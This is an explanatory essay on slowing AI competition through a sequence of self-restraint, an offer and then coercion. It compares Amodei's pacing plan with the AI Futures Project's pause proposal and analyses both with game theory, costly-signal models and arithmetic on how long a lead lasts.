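# Restrain first, then propose, then coerce: a sequence for slowing AI competition and its weaknesses

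## The three steps and the competition they are meant for

"Restrain first, then propose, then coerce" is a strategy for slowing a competition without waiting for the other side to agree. A company or government that fears a race in artificial intelligence first restrains itself by postponing a training run, keeping a finished model off the market, or no longer using its models to build better ones. It then offers its rivals a deal in which everyone accepts comparable limits. It uses pressure, such as cutting off their supply of computer chips, only if they refuse. The order matters because restraint should make the offer somewhat more credible, and a rejected offer should make coercion easier to justify to allies and to one's own public.

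The psychologist Charles Osgood gave the first step its best-known form in 1962, in a plan for easing the Cold War through small, announced concessions. The idea has returned because of the speed of AI development in 2026. The most capable models, called frontier models, now help to build their successors, and *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) describes development as outpacing government oversight and the companies' own safety measures. According to the paper, most developers would rather catch up on safety before accelerating further. But a developer that slows alone may lose its place to one that does not.

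### Two versions for AI

The purer version of the sequence comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the group's view as of December 1. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to "buy time and signal seriousness to China", and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. "If, and only if" the talks fail and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race to superintelligence regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China, while looking for ways to slow China down. In this fallback, the leader relaxes some of its own restraint as well as applying pressure.

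The group had already published a scenario of what success might look like. In *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), released in July, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They present the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

The other version is the work of Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading American developers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September for "pacing", by which he means slowing the growth of AI capabilities enough for safety work to keep up, without halting training or technical progress. His plan also has three steps:

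1. Each frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with roughly the access of employees, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments and who report incidents. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

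*'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, apart from redactions on a few grounds such as security. Within democracies, Amodei prefers capability checkpoints, under which a model able to break out of common test environments, for example, would need certified alignment properties before release. He sees four possible agreements with Beijing, from most to least likely. He considers a ban on using AI for bioweapons feasible. He thinks pre-release testing through a global standards body would be hard to enforce, and that a speed limit on AI that improves AI, modeled on the Cold War SALT treaties, is barely possible. He thinks a full pause is unlikely any time soon.

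The two plans look alike in outline and differ a good deal in substance, starting with what the first step gives up. An evaluator with a badge costs Anthropic some secrecy and some control over bad news, but does not by itself delay any model. Amodei calls this the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable, so he is building the means of checking before there is much restraint to check. Lifland would begin with the halt itself. (In November Anthropic added some modest delays of its own.)

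Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. On December 7, Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that Amodei would support a verifiable global freeze that included China. So he objects mainly to the unilateral pause that the AI Futures Project would start with.

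Much of this disagreement stems from different estimates of how much time safety needs. Amodei writes in his September essay that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low will take many years. If a year or two is enough, democracies might gain most of that time by slowing down among themselves. If safety needs many years, they cannot, and a deal with China becomes the purpose of the whole effort rather than the last and most doubtful item on the list.

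Amodei also would not wait for China to refuse anything before coercing it, and he writes that his steps need not come strictly in order. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes his request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", alongside a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad. The November essay restates the third step as pursuing coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". In his plan, the controls protect the American lead, which gives democracies room to slow down.

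That is a coherent reason for keeping them, but pressure that a rival will suffer whether or not it agrees gives it no reason to agree. Stan reports a similar complaint from the Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang, who objected that Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation, yet asks in the same essay for restrictions to slow China down.

Other proposals treat pressure differently. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, would have the United States ready to use "the threat of throttling" to bring China into a mutual pacing deal, so the threat would accompany the offer. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, would keep chips out of the talks altogether, arguing that safety work done as a half-hearted concession to another country will not succeed. US policy is also unsettled. Rhodium Group's *Recursive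 Self-Denial* (2026) described American technology controls in early December as at a crossroads between deal-making with China and robust enforcement.

### Companies and states

Amodei's first two steps concern competition between companies, while Lifland's sequence is about competition between states. The two kinds of competition are easy to confuse because the same companies are involved in both.

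Companies compete for customers, staff and investors under a government that could slow all of them at once. Unless it does, a company that holds back has to worry about every competitor that does not. Leicht and Singer warn that if even one major developer defects from an industry consensus, almost as much risk remains as with no consensus. They also point out that the industry has yet to agree whether "paced" development would mean a capability threshold, a share of computing power, or a division of resources between serving existing models and building new ones.

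Restraint can still spread among companies without any agreement. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He is describing his own firm's influence, and his account is easier to believe for practices that demand little of a company than for those that demand a lot. Still, the mechanism is plausible between firms that hire from the same pool. It has no obvious counterpart between the United States and China, which compete for military and economic power with no authority above them.

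A company's restraint does not commit its government. Anthropic does not decide what chips the United States exports, what the Pentagon builds, or whether officials turn to another supplier, and it cannot stop the government from disagreeing. On September 12, the day Amodei's first essay appeared, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly sided with him, according to Parekh. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) recounts that within two days President Trump had rejected the idea as a gift to China. The government's position can change, but it does so for the government's own reasons. Amodei notes that a later White House accord advocated steps similar to his first.

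Leicht and Singer report that some people argue the president could even use antitrust law to prevent companies from slowing down together. The state has far more control over companies than they have over it. In June the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for about twenty days.

Beijing sees less of a line between company and state. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", which Stan describes as treating a personal blog post like White House policy. Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese robotics researcher in the same report, argued that once people describe AI as the technology that settles national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". An American developer's call for export controls can therefore count in Beijing as American hostility, even though the developer's self-restraint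 doesn't bind the US government.

### How large the leads are

How much anyone can safely give up depends on the lead, meaning the time a rival would need, at its current pace, to reach the leader's present capability. In December 2026 the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. Lifland thinks a slowdown of many years is necessary, and he judges the American lead to be far shorter than that. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic was already warning in July that Chinese rivals were closing the gap quickly through unauthorized distillation. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

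The American advantage in hardware is much larger. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American computing power at about ten times China's. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls access to chips the most important ingredient in developing AI, which is why the company cares so much about export controls. Yet a tenfold advantage in chips evidently does not give America a lead of many years. One reason is copying, and another, which Sheehan stresses, is that Chinese researchers have been very inventive with far less computing power.

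*America First*, an essay on pacing, raises the possibility that slowing American models alone might slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. If copying is the main reason they keep up, the American lead would last longer under restraint than its present size suggests. This effect depends on how much Chinese progress derives from American models, so it would weaken as Chinese developers became more self-reliant.

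The gaps among American companies are narrower. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models as of December 2026, and none is far enough ahead to slow the frontier for long by restraining only itself. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission, but that lead is in sales and customers, and a rival can match Anthropic's models long before it matches Anthropic's revenue.

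A lead in models is also only one kind of lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) points out that one country may have the better model while the other has more robots, factories and working deployments. It argues that a difference in capability matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other. An advantage of a few months might matter enormously in finding flaws in the other side's military software, but might not matter at all in general benchmark scores.

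### Why rivals race when both would rather not

Four ideas from game theory and international relations explain why restraint is hard even for people who want it.

In a *prisoner's dilemma* between two AI developers, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Each developer's first choice is to race while the other holds back, followed by mutual restraint, then an all-out race, and finally holding back alone. Racing wins the prize if the rival holds back and avoids the worst outcome if the rival races, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. Restraining first doesn't help, because a rival with these preferences will respond by speeding up. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing or the prospect of losing cooperation later.

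An *assurance game* differs only in that each side prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome, including racing alone. This preference is reasonable for anyone who thinks a hastily built AI endangers its own builder. Each side will hold back if it expects the other to, and they race only out of fear of being the only one to hold back. Restraining first has a real chance of working here because it gives the other side the expectation of restraint it lacked.

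China's preferences could shift from the first game toward the second. Its foreign ministry dismissed the September calls for pacing as fearmongering, but Leicht and Singer think that position may change as Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Sheehan thinks each country should do some kinds of safety work for its own security, regardless of what the other does. Where he is right, there is no dilemma for the three-step strategy to solve.

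In a *security dilemma*, the steps one side takes to become safer make the other less safe. Amodei wants a large American lead partly so that American companies can slow down without falling behind. Bauschard observes that the same lead could make China think it is running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable. Secrecy makes this worse. Sheehan writes that leaders in both countries will understandably assume the worst if they have no information about the other side's testing and safeguards.

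Even with good information from inspectors about who is complying now, the *commitment problem* would remain: a promise is hard to believe when the side making it will later have reason to break it. A government can end a pause with a single order, and its successor may never have wanted one. The side that is behind has more reason to worry. If China accepted limits now, it would be trusting the United States not to exploit its lead later, when China would be less able to object. This helps explain why Salib expects China to reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

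When the leader pauses, its rival has to decide whether the work has stopped or is continuing in secret. When the leader then offers a bargain, the rival has to guess whether the leader would still honor it once breaking it became advantageous. If the leader makes a threat, the rival must believe both that pressure will follow a refusal and that the pressure will end if it agrees. The leader may know its own intentions, but the rival does not, so anyone planning one of these steps needs to work out beforehand why the rival would believe the leader.

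## Deciding whether one side can afford to go first

Whether a leader can risk restraining itself first depends on how likely the rival is to follow and how much the leader loses if the rival doesn't. Game theory has a simple test that combines the two, and most of the disagreement is about which numbers to use in it.

### How sure a first mover has to be

Suppose two sides each choose once between restraint and racing. Each of the four outcomes has some value to the side making the choice, and by convention these values have letters:

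| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | R | S |
| Race | T | P |

R is the payoff from mutual restraint, P from an all-out race, T from racing alone and S from restraining alone. If q is the chance that the rival restrains, restraint is worth qR + (1 − q)S on average and racing is worth qT + (1 − q)P. Restraint is at least as good as racing when

q ≥ (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

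Here P − S is what a side loses by holding back while its rival races, and R − T is what it gains by holding back when its rival does too. In an assurance game with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the loss is 2 and the gain is 1, so q, the chance that the rival holds back, must be at least 2/3 for restraint to make sense. A side that puts that chance at 60 percent should race, even though it prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome.

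Swapping the top two values, so that T = 4 and R = 3, turns this into a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is now better by 1 if the rival restrains and by 2 if the rival races. In a single round, racing is therefore the better choice whatever the value of q.

The test assumes that neither side sees the other's choice. But a first mover shows its choice, so q becomes the chance that the rival will restrain after seeing it. A rival will do so if it has assurance-game preferences and believes the restraint is real, so in practice q is mostly the chance that both conditions hold.

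S also depends on how long the pause lasts, since a developer that stops for two months loses far less than one that stops for good. If a short trial reduces the payoff by only 0.2, so that S is 1.8 instead of 0, the confidence required in the assurance game drops from 67 percent to 17 percent. This is probably the best argument for going first, but it works only if the first mover can tell that its rival has not followed and can resume work before the loss grows.

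### When the choice keeps coming up

Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma can still sustain restraint if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each restrains as long as the other does, and races forever after the first breach. A side that cheats gets T once and P in every later round, while a side that complies gets R every time. Let w be the weight on the future, meaning how much each round counts compared with the one before. Complying is worth R/(1 − w) and cheating is worth T + wP/(1 − w), so restraint can hold when

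w ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With T = 4, R = 3 and P = 2, the weight has to be at least one half.

A decisive AI breakthrough would undermine this bargain, because a threat to race later means little to a rival that may have won by then. The weight on the future must therefore include the chance that the competition will still be open. Suppose a government values next year at 90 percent of this year, but sees a 45 percent chance that someone will have won by then. Its effective weight is just under one half, so the bargain fails. The prospect of winning outright also raises T. If T were 10 instead of 4, the required weight would be 7/8.

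The same ratio appears in an economic model of an AI pause by Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Gan gives two countries prisoner's dilemma payoffs (T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1.0, S = 0.6) and assumes that monitoring may catch a secret advance while the other country can still respond. Mutual restraint can hold if the chance of catching the advance in time is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so 32 percent is not an estimate of what a real agreement needs. But the model shows that cheating has to be detected while retaliation can still be effective.

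In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any moment instead of in separate rounds. Safety improves at a steady rate, and once the leading firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study. At intermediate risk, either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium, and at high risk, racing regardless no longer is.

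One of the model's intermediate cases is close to the decision here. A firm slightly ahead slows to the speed of safety progress and lets its rival catch up. If the rival then slows as well, both stay safe. If the rival would race regardless, the leader ends up with 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profits, against 0.3448 from racing at once, a loss of only about 1.5 percent. However, the model doesn't include a point at which one firm wins everything. The case where both slow should also worry a government, because the follower slows only after it has drawn level, so the leader has to give up its whole lead.

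Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is easier to sustain when firms are patient and harder when progress is hidden, since a firm can then build a lead before its rival finds out.

### Which game is the AI race?

Writers on this subject rarely think an all-out race is a good outcome, but they disagree about whether racing alone is better than mutual restraint (whether T is larger than R).

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider a voluntary halt that starts once AI shows hazardous capabilities such as hacking. They think reciprocal restraint is implausible because militaries want exactly those capabilities, and each side would suspect the other of working in secret and carry on. They add that a lead in building AI that improves AI might last for years or indefinitely, so officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control rather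 than fall behind. Their alternative relies on the threat of sabotage.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from similar premises but reach the opposite conclusion. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care above all about survival. On these assumptions, a state that races alone invites a preemptive attack from a nuclear-armed rival. If it loses control of a system that can defeat any army, it has destroyed itself. Even if it keeps control, the few people in charge of the system could overturn the state's constitution. Racing alone is therefore much worse than it looks, which makes the race a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game.

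Their example sets R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, after a correction to their table, which swaps T and S for the game they describe. With these values, a state needs to be only 11 percent sure that its rival will hold back for it to do the same. That low threshold depends almost entirely on the large gap between R and T, which they chose rather than measured. In another of their examples, restraint fails. The United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If it regards Chinese domination as being as bad as extinction, it will build superintelligence even though it cares about survival.

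*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, shows how high the risk of losing control of the AI must be before the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 0, winning 1, losing to the rival −1, and losing control −9. With a 10 percent chance of losing control, racing alone is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as mutual restraint. Above 10 percent, the race becomes an assurance game, because each side does better to hold back if the other does. The essay points out that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more.

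The essay also correctly notes that the 10 percent threshold stays the same if losing to the rival gets worse, but the first mover then needs more confidence that its rival will restrain itself too. At a 12 percent risk of losing control, the first mover must be 81 percent sure of this. At a 20 percent risk, it must be 44 percent sure, or 55 percent if losing is twice as bad as winning is good. The race can therefore be an assurance game in which going first would be reckless. One reader of the essay objected that a leader who hopes AI will save them from dying of old age may value winning far more than the example allows.

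*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the danger of catastrophe drops out of the decision altogether. It describes a race in which the side that comes second loses its sovereignty, while a catastrophe would hit both sides alike. This conclusion makes sense if somebody will build the system anyway, because the danger is then the same whoever builds it first, and each side compares only winning with losing. The catastrophe also cancels out of P − S in the August essay, but it remains in R − T because mutual restraint means that nobody builds the system. The two arguments therefore differ mainly over whether mutual restraint is possible.

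Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for a leader and a follower. In their model a side that races has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. A side that pauses avoids that risk but is more likely to lose. They measure the cost of losing control against the value of winning safely, which they set at 1. Their formulas give the following results when the winner takes all and the technology is moderately uncertain:

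- Between equal rivals, each will pause if the other does once losing control costs 0.76, and will pause whatever the other does once it costs 2.16. In between, either a mutual pause or a race is stable, and the outcome depends on trust.
- If the leader has a 73 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice, it will pause whatever the follower does once losing control costs 0.70. The follower will match the pause only from 1.57.

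At any cost between 0.70 and 1.57, then, the leader stops and the follower tries to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". It is a problem for anyone planning to go first from a strong position, because a larger lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing to join. The model somewhat overstates the leader's willingness, because it assumes that a mutual pause still ends with one side winning safely, usually the leader. Beijing, however, may expect a real pause to end the same way.

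The model also has only two players, who choose once and agree on how bad a loss of control would be. Roussel and colleagues use it to show that a moratorium *can* serve a state's own interest, but they concede in an essay on the paper, *The Selfish Moratorium*, that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain from racing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether winning the race would bring a decisive advantage. They think such an advantage may require a very large lead, and that military strength may still depend on large numbers of weapons such as drones. If they are right, racing alone is worth less and the future matters more, both of which favor restraint. But a rival would also have less reason to attack the leader, which removes one of the dangers that Katzke and Futerman's argument relies on.

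The answer probably depends on the capability. Armies want AI that can break into an enemy's networks, and a country that gives this up alone may be weaker. But no army wants an AI it can't control, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves write that losing control is "highly likely and the default" if people start full-throttle automated AI research with today's safeguards. A government that believed them would gain little by starting such research alone. So their objection to halting alone is much stronger for military hacking tools than for AI that builds its own successors, although the same general-purpose models may do both jobs.

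### The lead as a budget

Before trying restraint, a leader can ask how long it could hold back and still be ahead if its rival never does the same. It doesn't have to settle which game it is in first.

Let L be the lead in months, r the reserve the leader wants to have left at the end, and s its own pace as a fraction of the rival's. During each month of restraint the rival gains 1 − s months, so restraint can last

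(L − r) / (1 − s) months.

A leader that is nine months ahead and wants to keep a three-month lead can stop completely for six months, or work at half the rival's pace for twelve. Those three months have to cover the time it takes to notice that the rival is still racing, decide what to do and restart the work, as well as any error in estimating how far ahead the leader was.

Nine months is a generous estimate of the American lead. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave it in late November as the most by which Chinese models might come to trail. *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), a forum exchange from earlier that month, compares two specific models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released on October 23, scored 162 on a capability index kept by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had first exceeded that score on April 23, six months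 earlier.

With a six-month lead and the same reserve, the leading side could pause fully for three months or work at half pace for six. That is more than enough for the one-month American slowdown that Abu Baker thinks would be safe, but far short of the many years that Lifland thinks safety needs. By this arithmetic, restraint by one side can only provide time to reach an agreement.

### Where the budget can go wrong

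The calculation works only if the leader can measure its lead. If it believes it has nine months but has six, a six-month pause uses up the whole lead, including the reserve. Comparisons of public models also miss models that each side has not released. The rival may also be pursuing different goals. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing along other lines of progress, partly because of Beijing's priorities.

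The formula also leaves out copying. A rival that copies the leader would slow down when the leader does. In Gan's model, the follower advances partly through its own research and partly through ideas that spread from the leader, which close a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stops, a follower that starts six months behind needs twelve months to catch up, so a leader that wants three months in reserve could stop for nine months instead of three.

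Both the twelve months and the six-month lead, however, come from the AI Futures Project. Gan worked backward from them and found that they are consistent only if about four fifths of the follower's initial progress comes from copying the leader. Anyone who expects a six-month lead to last a year under a full pause has to believe something similar about China.

In this model, the leader appears to give up even less by slowing down. It is never overtaken if it advances at least as fast as the follower's *own* research, which in Gan's example takes less than 1 percent of the leader's computing power. If the leader devotes only half a percent to capability research, the follower can overtake it after about 20 months. Even above the threshold, the follower may get close enough to leave the leader very little time to react.

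Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a capable rival can also catch up by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. One theft could erase a developer's whole margin for restraint overnight, but it could also erase a lead gained by racing. Poor security is therefore at least as much a reason to doubt the value of racing as to fear restraint.

Chips matter more than the length of a lead in months suggests. In Gan's model, a follower that starts six months behind catches up in twelve months, or in 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, considers America's large advantage in computing power its real edge over China. As AI improves, more computing power means more automated researchers and more experiments at once, so Parrack thinks pacing may slow the United States little or not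 at all overall. This depends on the United States keeping its advantage, and Parrack discusses what would happen if export controls failed, or if China pooled its chips and American companies did not.

How much the leader reduces the risk by pausing alone depends on whether the danger ends once the leader finishes. Using pessimistic assumptions from the AI Futures Project, Gan finds an 80 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, 29 percent if the leader alone pauses for a year and continues its safety research, and 27 percent if both pause. Pausing alone therefore works almost as well as an agreement of the same length. But Gan assumes here that the danger ends everywhere once the first country finishes, perhaps because that country can then defend against the other's AI. If the follower's less careful project stays dangerous until it finishes too, even a two-year mutual pause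 leaves the risk at 79 percent.

The relevant lead is over the nearest competitor that is still free to race. If the US government restrains every American developer, that competitor is Chinese. If Anthropic restrains only itself, the competitor is OpenAI or Google, and Anthropic has hardly any lead to give up.

In a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan estimates how little one company would achieve by slowing down alone. The estimate starts with three companies that put half their computing power into capability research, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If one of them nearly stops this research, the others cut their share only to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. A rule that slowed all three to the same degree would cut the risk to 6 percent. With a smaller commercial prize, the others may even respond to a slight slowdown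 by speeding up. A company that goes first therefore has to find a form of restraint that slows it only a little, or get its government to restrain its competitors as well.

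## Choosing a first act of restraint that a rival will believe

When a leader slows down, its rival can explain the slowdown in several ways. The leader may want a deal, but it may also have hit a technical problem, run short of chips, or continued the work in secret. A good first act of restraint makes the wish for a deal the most likely explanation and leaves the leader in a position it can accept if nobody follows.

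### Osgood's rules

Osgood called his 1962 plan GRIT, for Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction, and set it out in *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. One side makes a small concession, waits to see what the other does, and makes a larger one if the answer is good. In a passage that the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes, Osgood calls the process "more like courtship than marriage". His book and later summaries contain the following rules, which psychologists went on to test in laboratory games:

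- Announce the act beforehand and say what it is for. A rival that finds out afterward may take it for a breakdown or a budget cut.
- Carry it out on the announced date, whatever the rival has said by then. Keeping one promise on time gives the rival some reason to believe the next.
- Invite a reply without demanding one. A demand turns the act into an opening bid, and the rival may not want to look as if it is giving in.
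- Make the act clear and checkable, so that the rival doesn't have to rely on the first mover's word.
- Keep the power to retaliate. For Osgood this meant enough nuclear weapons to answer an attack. It protects the first mover and makes it harder to mistake restraint for weakness.
- Persist for a considerable time, even if the rival does nothing or trouble breaks out elsewhere. Governments are slow to change their minds about an enemy.
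- Take bigger risks only as the rival reciprocates. This limits what the first mover can lose.

Osgood also wanted the concessions to come from different fields, including science and trade as well as weapons, so that they would not all weaken the same part of a country's defenses. Each one should be hard to predict, so that the rival could not prepare to exploit it. Bidgood, a scholar of nuclear diplomacy, notes that Osgood's 1980 list of ten criteria put much more weight than before on protecting the first mover if the other side defects. More recent advocates have kept that emphasis. For example, a War on the Rocks article applying GRIT to North Korea proposed conciliatory steps "undergirded by strong deterrence".

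An AI developer could follow most of these rules easily. It could announce in March that it will start no large training run from May to July, invite other companies to do the same, and keep its chips and staff together so it could restart in August. Letting rivals verify the pause would be much harder. A satellite can photograph an empty missile silo, but it can't show whether a data center is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

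Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, studied three American and Soviet initiatives and differ from Osgood on two points. They advise raising an initiative privately with the rival before announcing it, because rivals often dismiss public gestures as propaganda. They also think a state hoping for a reply should choose steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse, while Osgood wanted to be able to reverse a step that failed. They acknowledge that three cases are few, but there are good theoretical reasons to think sacrifice matters.

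### Why cost makes restraint believable

Anyone can say they want a slowdown, including a developer that hopes its rival will slow down alone. A *costly signal* is an act that reveals a side's intentions because a side with other intentions would lose too much by doing it.

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a government can make a signal costly. It can *sink costs* by spending money it won't recover whatever happens next, for example on moving troops to a border. It can also *tie its hands* by arranging a penalty that it will suffer only if it breaks its word, for example by making a public promise that voters would punish it for abandoning. Fearon was writing about threats, but the distinction applies to restraint too. A developer sinks a cost when it leaves its chips idle for a month, and ties its hands when it signs a contract with a heavy penalty for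 restarting early.

In Fearon's model, governments do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely because they then find it harder to back down. A developer that ties its hands runs a similar risk, because it can't restart if its rival keeps racing. This fits poorly with Osgood's rule about keeping the power to retaliate. Sunk costs fit the rule better, because a developer that leaves its chips idle for a month still has the chips afterward. It can't recover the lost month, and that is the kind of irreversibility that matters to a suspicious rival.

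How far an act persuades depends on how many exploitative actors would also do it. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the first mover is trustworthy, meaning that it would keep to mutual restraint. The first mover then does something that 90 percent of trustworthy actors and 30 percent of exploitative ones would do. By Bayes' rule, the rival should now believe that it is trustworthy with probability

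(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.48 ≈ 56 percent.

If 80 percent of exploitative actors would do the same thing, the result is 0.27 / 0.83, or about 33 percent. The rival learns almost nothing, even though the first mover acts the same way in both cases.

Even 56 percent may be too low, because in the assurance game with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, a side had to be two-thirds sure of the other's restraint before holding back itself. A second, equally telling and independent act would raise the rival's belief to 79 percent, which is a good argument for Osgood's series of steps over a single large gesture. But it would take ten of the weaker acts to raise the rival's belief as much as one strong act, and the weaker acts would probably not be independent, because a developer that fakes one concession that gives up little will readily fake the next. Bidgood cites a related objection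 by the international relations scholar Nicholas Wheeler that nothing in GRIT ensures that a side which behaved well over small matters will do so when the stakes and the temptation are higher.

Andrew Kydd's 2000 model of reassurance addresses how large the first step should be. Each side is either trustworthy or exploitative, and only that side knows which. The two sides first choose whether to cooperate on a small part of what is at stake, then on the rest. Cooperating in the first round builds trust if that part is large enough that an exploitative side would rather cheat immediately, but small enough that a trustworthy side will risk it.

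A simplified example with one first mover shows how narrow that range can be. Say the first mover gives up a share *a* of the competition, and there is a 60 percent chance that the rival will then hold back on the remainder. For a trustworthy first mover, giving up the whole competition alone would cost 3 and full mutual restraint would gain 4. It will take the first step if

0.6 × 4 × (1 − a) ≥ 3a,

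which is true for any share up to 44 percent. An exploitative first mover also gains 4 if it can race while its rival holds back, but giving up the whole competition costs it 6, because a lead is what it wants. It will therefore fake restraint only up to a share of 29 percent. Between 29 and 44 percent, restraint is both affordable for a trustworthy side and too expensive to fake.

If exploiting the rival is worth 8 instead of 4, the exploitative side will also fake restraint up to 44 percent, so no first step is both safe and persuasive. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why AI is a hard case for GRIT. If the winner could gain a decisive advantage, an exploitative developer would make a large sacrifice to get its rival to stop. Rivals who expect AI's benefits to be spread more widely have more room for a convincing first step.

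The Belfer Center describes the same dilemma in Osgood's plan. Each step had to be small and reversible enough not to endanger the United States, yet "large and indisputable enough" to convince the adversary that something had changed. Advice varies on whether to err toward smaller or larger steps. Freeman (2025), in *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations*, recommends starting with steps that require little sacrifice, many of them not much more than statements by leaders, and says the stronger party usually has to go first. Freeman rates an agreement on military AI as a step that would require a large sacrifice from Washington.

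Freeman's easy steps and the harder ones that Bidgood and Revill recommend probably suit different purposes. A statement or a hotline can open a conversation and make a crisis less dangerous. But a statement would do little to persuade Beijing that the United States won't exploit a Chinese slowdown, because it is close to the act that 80 percent of exploiters would also do.

### What the available restraints would delay

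The same test applies to Anthropic's measures of November 2026. The company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns general abilities from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

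Lifland reports a much smaller effect. In the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's staff and models can keep running experiments and improving algorithms during the delay, so the training run should benefit from several weeks of extra work when it starts.

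Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period, during which it will not use a new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable. For legislation, Amodei proposes an initial 60 to 90 days. A waiting period acts directly on the feedback from one model to the next, and its effects accumulate because it applies again to each new model. Lifland gives these median delays:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
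|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

Full automation of AI research here means roughly the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect this in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). The figures for the longer wait assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement to a model, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. The figures for the shorter wait assume that Anthropic keeps it up throughout the period of rapid progress, though the company has so far adopted it as an experiment. All of these figures are medians of wide distributions.

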